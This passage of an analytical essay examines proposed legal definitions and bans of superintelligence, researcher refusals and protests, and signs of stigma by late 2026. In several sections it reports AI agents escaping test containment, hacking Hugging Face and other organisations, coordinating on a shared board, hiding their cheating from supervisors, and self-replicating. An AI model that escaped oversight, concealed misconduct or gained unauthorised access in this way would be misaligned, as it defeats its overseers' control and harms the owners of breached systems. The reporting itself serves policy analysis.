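| Self-replication | A system copies itself to other computers without approval | Testers, and security staff who find the copies | Software that starts extra copies of itself to handle demand | Simple programs can do it, and a dangerous system might not |

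### Ability compared with people

On 3 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a summary of a bill to ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined it as AI with abilities that "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Since matching human abilities was enough, the ban would have started at about the level of AGI. By the time they introduced the bill on 23 September, Sanders and Casar had raised the threshold. Their release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

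Other texts set an even higher threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concerns AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". An ordinance in Bloomington, Indiana, covers systems capable of "vastly outperforming any human".

Suppose a company built an AI that was as good as an average accountant, programmer and translator at their jobs, but no better. The summary of 3 September might well forbid it, but the other three definitions would not. Such an AI would be enormously valuable, so the choice between "match" and "exceed" could determine whether a ban applied to the industry's next release or only to a distant goal. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on the day the summary came out, and people were soon arguing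 over whether it was already AGI. If the summary had been law, the answer might have determined whether OpenAI was committing a crime.

Setting the line higher risks acting too late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that an AGI able to automate AI research could lead rapidly to something far more capable. The MIRI researchers therefore treat superintelligence as the danger but want to halt development well before it, and their definition of superintelligence does not specify where to stop.

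### Power over governments

The American bill has a second test, which covers any AI able to destroy or disempower humanity. The British campaign group ControlAI uses only this kind of test in its draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, proposed with the MP Alex Sobel, describes AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, combines the two approaches. According to Congress Docket, it covers AI that could operate autonomously for long periods, outperform people across domains and potentially modify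 itself to get round human control.

These definitions are closer to what people fear than a comparison of test scores, and almost nobody would publicly defend building a machine that could overthrow the state. But they concern an ability the machine has not yet used. Testers can look for that ability in simulations, but a developer can always reply that a simulation is unrealistic. The British wording is also broad enough that it might cover a tool that helped criminals "circumvent" the police on a large scale, even if nobody else would define that tool as a superintelligence.

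ControlAI's draft tries to solve this problem by also restricting "precursors", which inspectors could find earlier. Four of them are skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. A system has such a skill only if it can use it with little or no human direction. Evidence of autonomous hacking already exists. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to their assignment. Nobody thinks those agents could have defeated the British army, but under the draft, work designed to materially improve such a skill counts as facilitating superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

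This makes the breach easier to see, but the skills also have good uses. A security firm that trains a model to break into its clients' networks so the firm can repair the weaknesses is improving a skill the draft treats as a warning sign. An AI that ran a profitable shop by itself might also qualify if it earned enough to buy its own computing power.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), that computers perform while training a model. The MIRI draft prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) and requires official approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need no permission.

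Inspectors could check compliance with such a rule because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored facilities. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so an unmonitored cluster of 16 would have to run continuously for about two years to reach 10²⁴. It could reach 10²², the level at which approval is required, in about a week. The cap would therefore slow down secret forbidden runs but leave smaller runs easy to hide. It would also subject any university laboratory with 20 such chips to inspection, whatever it was studying.

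American proposals set the number higher. S. 2938 uses 10²⁶ operations. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵, though neither the sponsors' summary nor their release includes that figure. That threshold applies to the temporary pause, while the permanent ban depends on what a system can do. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment.

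A numerical limit is precise but doesn't horrify people, though a taboo may not need it to. Many countries define drunk driving by a blood-alcohol limit that few drivers could explain, and people are ashamed of driving drunk rather than of exceeding a particular reading. Similarly, the public could condemn "building superintelligence" while inspectors counted computing operations.

Unlike an alcohol limit for drivers, a computing threshold would become outdated, because the same amount of computing produces more capable models every year. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce what had once taken 8 × 10²⁴. The MIRI researchers accept this, so they would let governments revise their threshold and would also restrict research into better algorithms. Frequent revision would make it harder for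 a number to become customary. The 14-day limit on embryo research never had this problem, because embryos develop at the same speed every year.

### One model under several rules

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B, a model that anyone can download, in August 2025. The MIRI researchers estimate that training it took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is five times their limit, so under their treaty no company could train such a model again. It is half the reported limit in the Sanders–Casar bill, so the American pause would not cover it, and a twentieth of the limit in S. 2938.

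The definitions based on ability give a different set of answers. The model does not exceed people across most domains, so it falls outside the permanent ban in Sanders and Casar's bill. It also could not subvert the British state. Under the 2023 letter, however, training it was wrong because it is more capable than GPT-4. The wording of 3 September is open to argument, since the model writes code, answers examination questions and translates, and nobody has settled how many tasks make "a broad range".

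The treaty would preserve access to existing AI, so people could presumably keep using gpt-oss-120B even though training it again would be forbidden. This might help a stigma form, since nobody would have to feel guilty about a product they already used.

The thresholds can also miss the systems they are meant to catch. If a company found a far more efficient method and trained a system that surpassed everyone with 9 × 10²³ operations, the run would fall just below the treaty's prohibition. Stopping it would depend on officials noticing the danger when they were asked to approve the run. Under the definitions based on ability, the same system would clearly be a breach.

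### AI that builds or copies itself

Recursive self-improvement is an attractive place to draw the line because it is the process by which people might lose control. Casar told reporters that the American bill targets it, and the sponsors' release refers to halting "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". ControlAI's draft is more exact. It treats automated AI research as an "accelerant" and makes intentional work towards it a separate offence. The offence applies when AI acts with "material autonomy", meaning that the AI determines or materially influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

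Under this wording, a company could comply by having an engineer approve each stage. If the AI proposed a thousand experiments a day, the engineer might approve them without understanding any. The draft's test for dangerous skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but this definition omits those words. The definition also covers AI that designs or optimizes specialized chips, which could save a great deal of electricity. Self-improvement has no obvious starting point, because companies hand tasks to AI one at a time.

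Self-replication looks more like a single event. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Campaigners could tie this rule to an older norm against releasing programs that spread by themselves. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released one that spread across the early internet, and an American court convicted him. Most programmers still regard releasing such a worm as disgraceful.

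But the Beijing wording rules out the ability to copy, and a model is a set of files, which are easy to copy. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two freely available models had copied themselves when given suitable software and told to. The researchers said this crossed a red line. Few others were alarmed, because the copies ran on the same machine and neither model was especially capable. A rule against unauthorized copying outside a laboratory would be easier to follow, but once a superintelligence had broken it, shutting down the original would no longer be enough to stop the system.

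### The Bloomington ordinance

Bloomington, home of Indiana University's main campus, tried to put one of these lines into local law. In 2023, council member Dave Rollo proposed a resolution for a moratorium on general AI until its alignment with human values was "guaranteed". B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn* reports that he withdrew it after the university weighed in. The council passed a resolution against AGI research in the summer of 2026, and in October Rollo introduced a binding ordinance, which passed 7–0 on 4 November.

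The ordinance defines superintelligence as technology that vastly outperforms any human and improves itself autonomously. RedState (2026), a conservative site that opposed the measure, quotes its central sentence, which forbids any person or corporation from distributing superintelligence in the city or deploying it on the premises of a citizen or business. The ordinance did not prohibit building superintelligence, so a company in California could have built it and faced a fine of at most $2,500 a day if someone in Bloomington then used it.

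Accounts differ on how the council could have lifted the ban. According to RedState, scientists would first have had to agree, with 99.9999 per cent certainty, that the technology was safe, and more than 95 per cent of registered voters would then have had to vote for repeal. Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* reports that the council had removed the 95 per cent requirement by amendment, along with possible fines for users. The local account is probably more reliable because it describes what the council changed between October and the vote, and RedState may have relied on the earlier version.

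Critics attacked the definition. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared the ordinance to a law against "drugs that are too strong" and asked how anyone would know. He also thought AI had arguably reached the threshold already. Rollo thought it had not, and expected that to happen once AI did essentially all the work of training AI. If the ban's author and an informed critic disagree about whether the forbidden AI already exists, residents are unlikely to know whom to shame for building it.

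Rollo conceded that nobody could enforce the ordinance yet. He said fining OpenAI would make no difference, and that he wanted hundreds of cities to pass similar laws so that higher levels of government had to respond. This is the strategy of a norm entrepreneur, who cares more about declaring the rule than about the penalty. But the early reaction included a good deal of mockery. Cate said everyone he had sent the news to had "laughed out loud". The mockery embarrassed the person who proposed the rule in Bloomington, whereas a working taboo embarrasses the people who break it.

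On 19 November Mayor Kerry Thomson announced she would veto the ordinance. According to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance*, she accepts that AI carries risks but objects that "passing a law carries responsibilities beyond stating a principle". She asked how the city would identify violations and what authority it had over them, and worried that enforcement might mean monitoring people's private digital activity. If a ban depends on what software can do rather than how much computing went into it, a small city has little to inspect except its residents' laptops.

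### Could purpose decide?

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines its weapons largely by purpose, because many poisons are also industrial materials. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. Article II counts a toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the Convention, such as industry, farming, medicine and research. The type and quantity must also suit the declared purpose.

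The Convention supports this general rule with lists of chemicals. It allows each country at most one tonne of nerve agents and similar chemicals, for uses such as research and protection. Factories that make large amounts of phosgene must declare it and may be inspected. Chlorine is on none of the lists, but the general rule still covered the chlorine dropped on Douma. Because the rule depends on what a chemical is meant for, it also applies to poisons that nobody had invented in 1993.

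A ban based on purpose would work badly for uncontrollable AI. Phosgene is dangerous in war because somebody intends to release it, so it makes sense to forbid that intention. Companies that pursue superintelligence say they want to cure diseases and make people richer, and many of their staff surely mean it. They would pass a test of purpose, but their good intentions would not protect anyone if they lost control of the system.

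ControlAI's draft explicitly rejects such a test. An accused developer could not defend himself by showing that his work was "intended to produce benefits of any kind", that he followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was a by-product of other research. He could be guilty if he meant to develop or facilitate a superintelligence, whatever his reasons, or if he recklessly ignored a substantial risk that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have taken. The recklessness standard is one way to deal with builders who may sincerely believe they are in control, because the law, and perhaps public opinion, could blame them for believing it too easily.

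The chemical rule's requirement that types and quantities fit the declared purpose may be worth borrowing. If a hospital supplier declared that it was training a system to find tumours in scans, inspectors could ask whether the amount of computing and the training data made sense for that task, and whether the system had picked up skills it did not need, such as writing malicious software. These questions would be easy for a developer of narrow tools to answer but hard for one secretly attempting something broader.

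Inspectors could not check a general-purpose assistant against its declared purpose, because that purpose is to help with anything. No amount of computing is obviously too much for it, and no skill is out of place. Regulations under ControlAI's draft would also have to deal with harmless-looking abilities that are "liable to produce transferable gains" in dangerous ones. Programming is the clearest example, since a model that writes better code for a bank will usually also be better at breaking into one. Programming is also among the skills that customers pay for most readily. A purpose test could therefore protect specialized AI from a stigma on superintelligence, but for the most profitable products regulators would have to rely on limits on computing and on particular skills.

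## Could researchers refuse to build it?

Wherever lawmakers draw the line, a company's own researchers will usually be the first to know when the company crosses it. They could also refuse to do the work. Professions have sometimes kept their members out of legal, well-paid activities, mostly by making those activities disgraceful.

### How a profession enforces a taboo

Peer esteem is the most basic tool for enforcing a taboo. A scientist whom colleagues despise loses collaborators, invitations and students, even if she has broken no rule. Employers can refuse to hire people who did the taboo work, applicants can avoid employers who offer it, and journals can reject papers on it. In professions that legally require a licence, such as medicine, a disciplinary board can end a career. He Jiankui lost his reputation and his job, and went to prison, after he edited human embryos.

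Conscience clauses protect people who refuse to do work they morally object to. Britain's Abortion Act of 1967 lets doctors and nurses refuse to take part in abortions except in emergencies, and American federal law lets prison staff refuse to take part in federal executions. Without such a clause, most American employees who refuse an assignment can lose their jobs.

AI researchers have few of these tools, because they don't need a licence to work and their companies don't depend on journals. Peer esteem remains, but the peers whose opinion matters most to a frontier researcher often work for the same few companies.

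### Earlier refusals

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up, and he left. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit for reasons of conscience before the bomb was ready. Security officials suspected him of spying, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his example could not persuade any of them. He later wrote that scientific curiosity was the reason people most often gave for staying, and that some feared for their careers.

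In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, which the main American funder of medical research adopted the next year. The moratorium required little of researchers, since it lasted only months and they expected it to end. Most of them also depended on public grants.

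Physicists tried to deprive President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) of researchers. SDI was meant to shield the United States from Soviet missiles, and many physicists thought it unworkable and dangerous. In 1985 groups at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures on a pledge neither to seek nor to accept SDI money. About 6,500 academics had signed by the following spring, including more than half of the professors in the twenty leading physics departments. The programme still received more research proposals than it could fund. It ran for years and spent about $30 billion but never built the shield, largely because the technology fell short and the Soviet Union collapsed. The pledge probably did more to convince Congress and the newspapers that experts doubted the plan than to keep researchers from working on it.

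The American medical profession has largely refused to help with executions for more than forty years, but states have still executed more than 1,400 prisoners by lethal injection, a method that imitates a medical procedure. The American Medical Association declared in 1980 that physicians should not take part, and in 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology said it would revoke the certification of members who did. In February 2006 two anaesthetists withdrew hours before California was due to execute Michael Morales, and the state has not executed anyone since. Other states used paramedics, prison staff and a few willing doctors, and passed laws to hide their names.

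Protests by Google's staff changed company policy for a time. In 2018 employees learned that Google was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven to analyse drone footage with AI. About 4,000 signed a letter of protest and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025. According to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, roughly 600 employees petitioned the company in April 2026 to avoid classified military work, but it agreed to the work anyway. Several researchers then resigned. One, Alex Turner, wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such an agreement.

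### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list of signatories made that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Early in August the programmer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324.

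An open letter from frontier lab employees, reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, warns of "a real risk" that progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not ask anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause".

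Signatories also disagreed about what pacing should involve. In comments reported by The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google called pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred having a plan to reacting in panic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. OpenAI's Micah Carroll wrote that an indefinite ban on AI development might become urgent.

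Nate Soares, president of MIRI, thought the letter too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, they would close it at once, and would not begin a statement by praising the commutes it could offer. thezvi replied that the vague wording allowed so many people to sign.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter shows that many insiders are worried, but it is weak evidence of a stigma. Physicists who signed the SDI pledge gave up money, whereas the letter's signatories called on the government to act and promised nothing about their own conduct. The letter attributes the danger to competitive pressure, so people could sign without feeling ashamed of their jobs, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Even so, 267 people signed anonymously. Some may have feared trouble at work, while others may have wanted to avoid attention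 from strangers.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, signed the July letter under his own name. On 8 September he resigned and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. He also called on other staff to rethink their work (*Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

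Coxon objected to taking part in the race at all, rather than to a particular offence by Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but expected the race to push companies into cutting corners. He had considered moving to a safety role, but told reporters that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race" (quoted in Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*). This objection is closer to a taboo than anything in the July letter, because it treats even well-meant work near the forbidden activity as tainted.

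Other researchers had resigned with warnings before Coxon. The Greek article *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (Nikitas, 2026) lists nine. *The world is in peril* (Müller, 2026) describes how Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 because he could not reconcile the job with his values. Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that Coxon's exit looked fairly ordinary, and that news of it spread because the Hugging Face attack and other events that year had already made people outside the industry uneasy.

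People also judged Coxon by what he had given up. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University in November, he called them "blood money" but said he was keeping them because "I like money, bro." The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that people ridiculed him on social media, and that a few days later he promised to donate the full value of the shares to AI safety organizations. The ridicule suggests that part of the public already held him to a moral standard on this subject and expected him to give up money he considered tainted.

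### Protests outside the offices

Some protesters have appealed directly to staff. In September 2026 dozens of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's and urged employees to quit, according to *Extincția este pe masă*, a report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. Most protests have aimed at executives. On 11 July about 400 people marched on three companies' San Francisco offices and asked every chief executive to promise to pause if all the other major labs credibly did the same, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). The organizer, Michaël Trazzi, is a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025.

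Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. He demanded that the company stop recursive self-improvement and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty (Davis 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). He reasoned that a fast of forty days or more would be "bad press for Anthropic" (Tom's Hardware, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). His method depends on the company caring what people think of it. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho 2026) notes a gap between the movement's urgency and its openness to drastic measures.

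### Legal protection for those who speak out

In a 2024 letter covered by TIME, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind explained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report crimes and much of what worried them was legal. The signatories asked companies to stop using contracts that forbade criticism, create an anonymous channel for concerns, support open criticism and not retaliate.

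California has since addressed part of this with a 2025 law, SB 53, which protects employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only reports to officials or to certain people inside the company. Coxon worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and he complained publicly, so the law probably would not have protected him. It also gives no one the right to keep a job while refusing to do part of it.

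Employers and staff can also disagree about why someone was fired. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after investigating their contacts with an outside researcher. The company told the Wall Street Journal that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not punished them for raising concerns. The three dispute this account and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, according to the version printed by the Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Whoever is right, other employees may conclude that talking to outsiders is risky.

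### Should people condemn individual researchers?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks campaigners have been too polite. He argues that people pass moral judgement on other people more readily than on abstract forces such as competition. If campaigners say that a company is risking everyone's children but remain friendly with its engineers, he thinks the public will conclude that they don't mean it. He wants them to call those who lead, fund, staff and defend the industry reckless and evil, and to ostracize them. He would include safety staff, whose work he regards as public relations. He would lift the ostracism for those who quit and tell the public what they saw.

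In his 2023 essay *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, Miller expected a strong stigma to reach into AI researchers' private lives. Friends, parents and possible partners would turn away from the researchers, who are used to being admired. Many have skills that other industries want, so he thought most would leave the field.

Some critics accept the stigma but would attach it to the work, telling a researcher that what he is doing is evil without calling him an evil person. They think calling him evil ends the conversation and makes it harder for him to change his mind gradually. Miller answers that a decade of friendly conversation has not slowed the companies. After someone brought up Adolf Eichmann, a chief organizer of the Holocaust, in an online discussion, an alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that such comparisons made him less willing to talk to the people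 making them. He is hardly a neutral judge of a tactic aimed at him, but his reaction is relevant because the tactic would have to persuade people like him.

Another objection is that stigma would first drive out the researchers who care most about what others think of the risk, and the people who replaced them would care less. Miller's own essay contains some evidence for this. He observes that researchers in long-stigmatized fields, such as the study of race and intelligence, have become unusually disagreeable and thick-skinned. A company staffed by such people might be worse at noticing danger and much harder to shame.

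Critics also doubt that a moderate stigma would achieve anything. One compared AI to pornography, which is a huge industry even though many people look down on it. He thought only a stigma as universal as the one on incest would hinder AI. Miller replied that a few people with cheap equipment can make pornography, whereas frontier AI needs large investments, rare skills and rented computing power, so disapproval could hinder it at more points. I think Miller is right about the difference, but for now it is a better argument for stigmatizing companies, lenders and suppliers than for stigmatizing junior engineers.

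### "If we don't do it, somebody else will"

Researchers uneasy about their work often say refusing to do it would be pointless. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Canadian members of parliament that this belief is one of the industry's main motives, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

Economics suggests that companies would not fully replace the researchers who leave, although the claim, taken literally, is that they would. Suppose that a 10 per cent rise in pay would attract 2 per cent more qualified researchers and lead companies to employ 6 per cent fewer. If 100 researchers resign, companies bid up pay to replace them, and employment settles about 75 lower, because the share of departures that companies don't replace is 6 ÷ (6 + 2). These figures are invented, but in general, the harder it is to find or train new people, the more each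 refusal matters. Companies could replace nearly everyone only if qualified people were plentiful, and they would not pay frontier researchers so much if that were so.

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who needs work and is offered a job developing chemical weapons. If he declines, the job will go to someone who will do it with more zeal. Judged by results alone, George should take it. Williams thought this reasoning ignored each person's special responsibility for what he himself does. Many safety researchers at AI companies have faced George's choice and taken the job, and some of them may well have made the systems safer.

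Coordinated refusal avoids much of the problem, because the colleagues who would have stepped in have refused too. AI staff have shown that they can coordinate. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back as chief executive within days. But they were acting to restore the company's leadership, and their shares were at stake, so the episode is little evidence of whether they would act against their own interests. Trazzi's conditional demand could be adapted into a pledge by staff to refuse certain work, which would take effect only once enough colleagues at every leading company had signed.

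Coxon's departure had a political effect, but it is very unlikely to have slowed Anthropic's research. Senator Sanders cited the departure as he prepared his bill to ban superintelligence, and the New York City Council asked Coxon to testify. Coxon has since said that only political action will slow AI companies.

### When AI does the research

Rotblat's colleagues, the SDI physicists and the anaesthetists in California could all withhold work that only people could do. AI researchers may soon lose that advantage. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and the figure is rough because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even a much lower share would matter if it kept growing.

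A company that needs only fifty researchers, rather than a thousand, can choose people who have no doubts that the work is acceptable. Resignations would also disrupt it less, since it could give the work to its AI models the same day. Refusal by the people who make chips and build data centres would then have more effect than refusal by researchers. Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that chips were a key point for intervention.

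AI systems could in principle refuse too. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that people who tried to seize power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to refuse such help as a conscientious employee might. That instruction does not cover AI research as such. Anthropic also decides what its models will refuse, and can retrain them if they refuse too much.

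## What signs of stigma were visible by the end of 2026?

In October 2025 a ban on superintelligence was mostly a demand in an open letter. A year later, legislators in Washington and London had introduced bills to enact one, and the American vice-president had told AI companies to stop if they were building Frankenstein. People had become more worried and more willing to demand a ban. But the four markers of a taboo (silence, denial, justification and punishment) suggest that few of the people building superintelligence were ashamed of it.

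### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

Much of the change followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Axios reported that the models tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors.

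Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and that Anthropic found its models had broken into three organizations. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the partner that helped run the tests. Meta reported a similar incident.

Calls for a ban predated the break-in. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) had asked the British government to outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence. In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), a peer asked ministers to prevent its development in Britain and champion a treaty against it. After July, legislators turned these demands into bills within two months. Senator Sanders cited the break-in as a reason for his bill, and a statement that world leaders signed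 in September referred to AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems".

The break-in gave campaigners their first example of a developer losing control, which made that fear more believable. It did less to make building superintelligence shameful, because critics mainly objected to carelessness. A company could answer that criticism by building better test environments and reporting accidents sooner, without giving up any plan to build superintelligence.

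### Silence

If building superintelligence were taboo, as making nerve gas is, companies would avoid saying that they wanted to do it. In 2025 they advertised it. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a letter that summer that "developing superintelligence is now in sight" and promised to bring "personal superintelligence to everyone" (reprinted in SVDaily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta*, 2025). Meta named its research unit Meta Superintelligence Labs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had already started a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Microsoft announced a superintelligence team in November 2025.

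Sutskever calls the superintelligence he wants to build "safe", Zuckerberg calls his "personal" and Microsoft calls its "humanist", perhaps because the word "superintelligence" alone worries people. No company says it wants a superintelligence that people could not control. A stigma against building the uncontrollable kind may therefore already exist, but it does not restrict builders, since each of them can say that its own system will be controllable.

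The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a campaigning think tank, published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 in response to this openness. The preamble objected that many leading AI companies had made superintelligence their stated goal. The early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, both signed. Other signatories included Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year.

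The Statement was hard to dismiss as the cause of one party or profession because its signatories were so varied. But most of them had nothing to give up by signing, and the heads of the leading AI companies, whose conduct the norm would govern, did not sign.

The American government has since made the word more ordinary. The Trump administration has told officials to write "super intelligence" for AI in general and has put the term in the name of its AI testing body, which Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

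Leaders at the United Nations in September 2026 did not call for a ban. On 21 September, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). FLI described it as a declaration by 22 countries, but its 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland accounts for two of them, because its president and prime minister both signed. Another country had joined by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

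The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious accidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". The text never mentions superintelligence. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that it does not propose a slowdown outright, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it is not binding and leaves the thresholds undefined. According to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

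*Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This is an example of grafting, but the IAEA helps countries use nuclear energy while checking that they don't divert material to bombs. An agency modelled on it would supervise the building of advanced AI, and could make the work more respectable. The leaders may also have left out a ban to win more signatures, so the omission is weak evidence of what they privately think of one.

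### Denial

People who break a taboo usually hide it. AI companies did not hide their goal or, for the most part, their accidents, and Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found. Disclosures did come in stages, but the delays are poor evidence of a taboo, because any company that had broken into someone else's computers would worry about lawsuits and customers. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that OpenAI confirmed only in September that software built on its models had targeted another website before Hugging Face. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, claimed that the agents had begun probing Hugging Face for weaknesses almost two months before the attack, according to Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, a Romanian account of a Guardian report.

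In 2026, people more often denied that the danger existed. Trump wrote that AI taking over the world was a hoax. On the opposite political side, the cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that there was "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the real threat was the people who controlled the software, according to Common Dreams. Either belief would slow the growth of a taboo, because people have little reason to despise someone for trying to do something they think is impossible.

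### Justification

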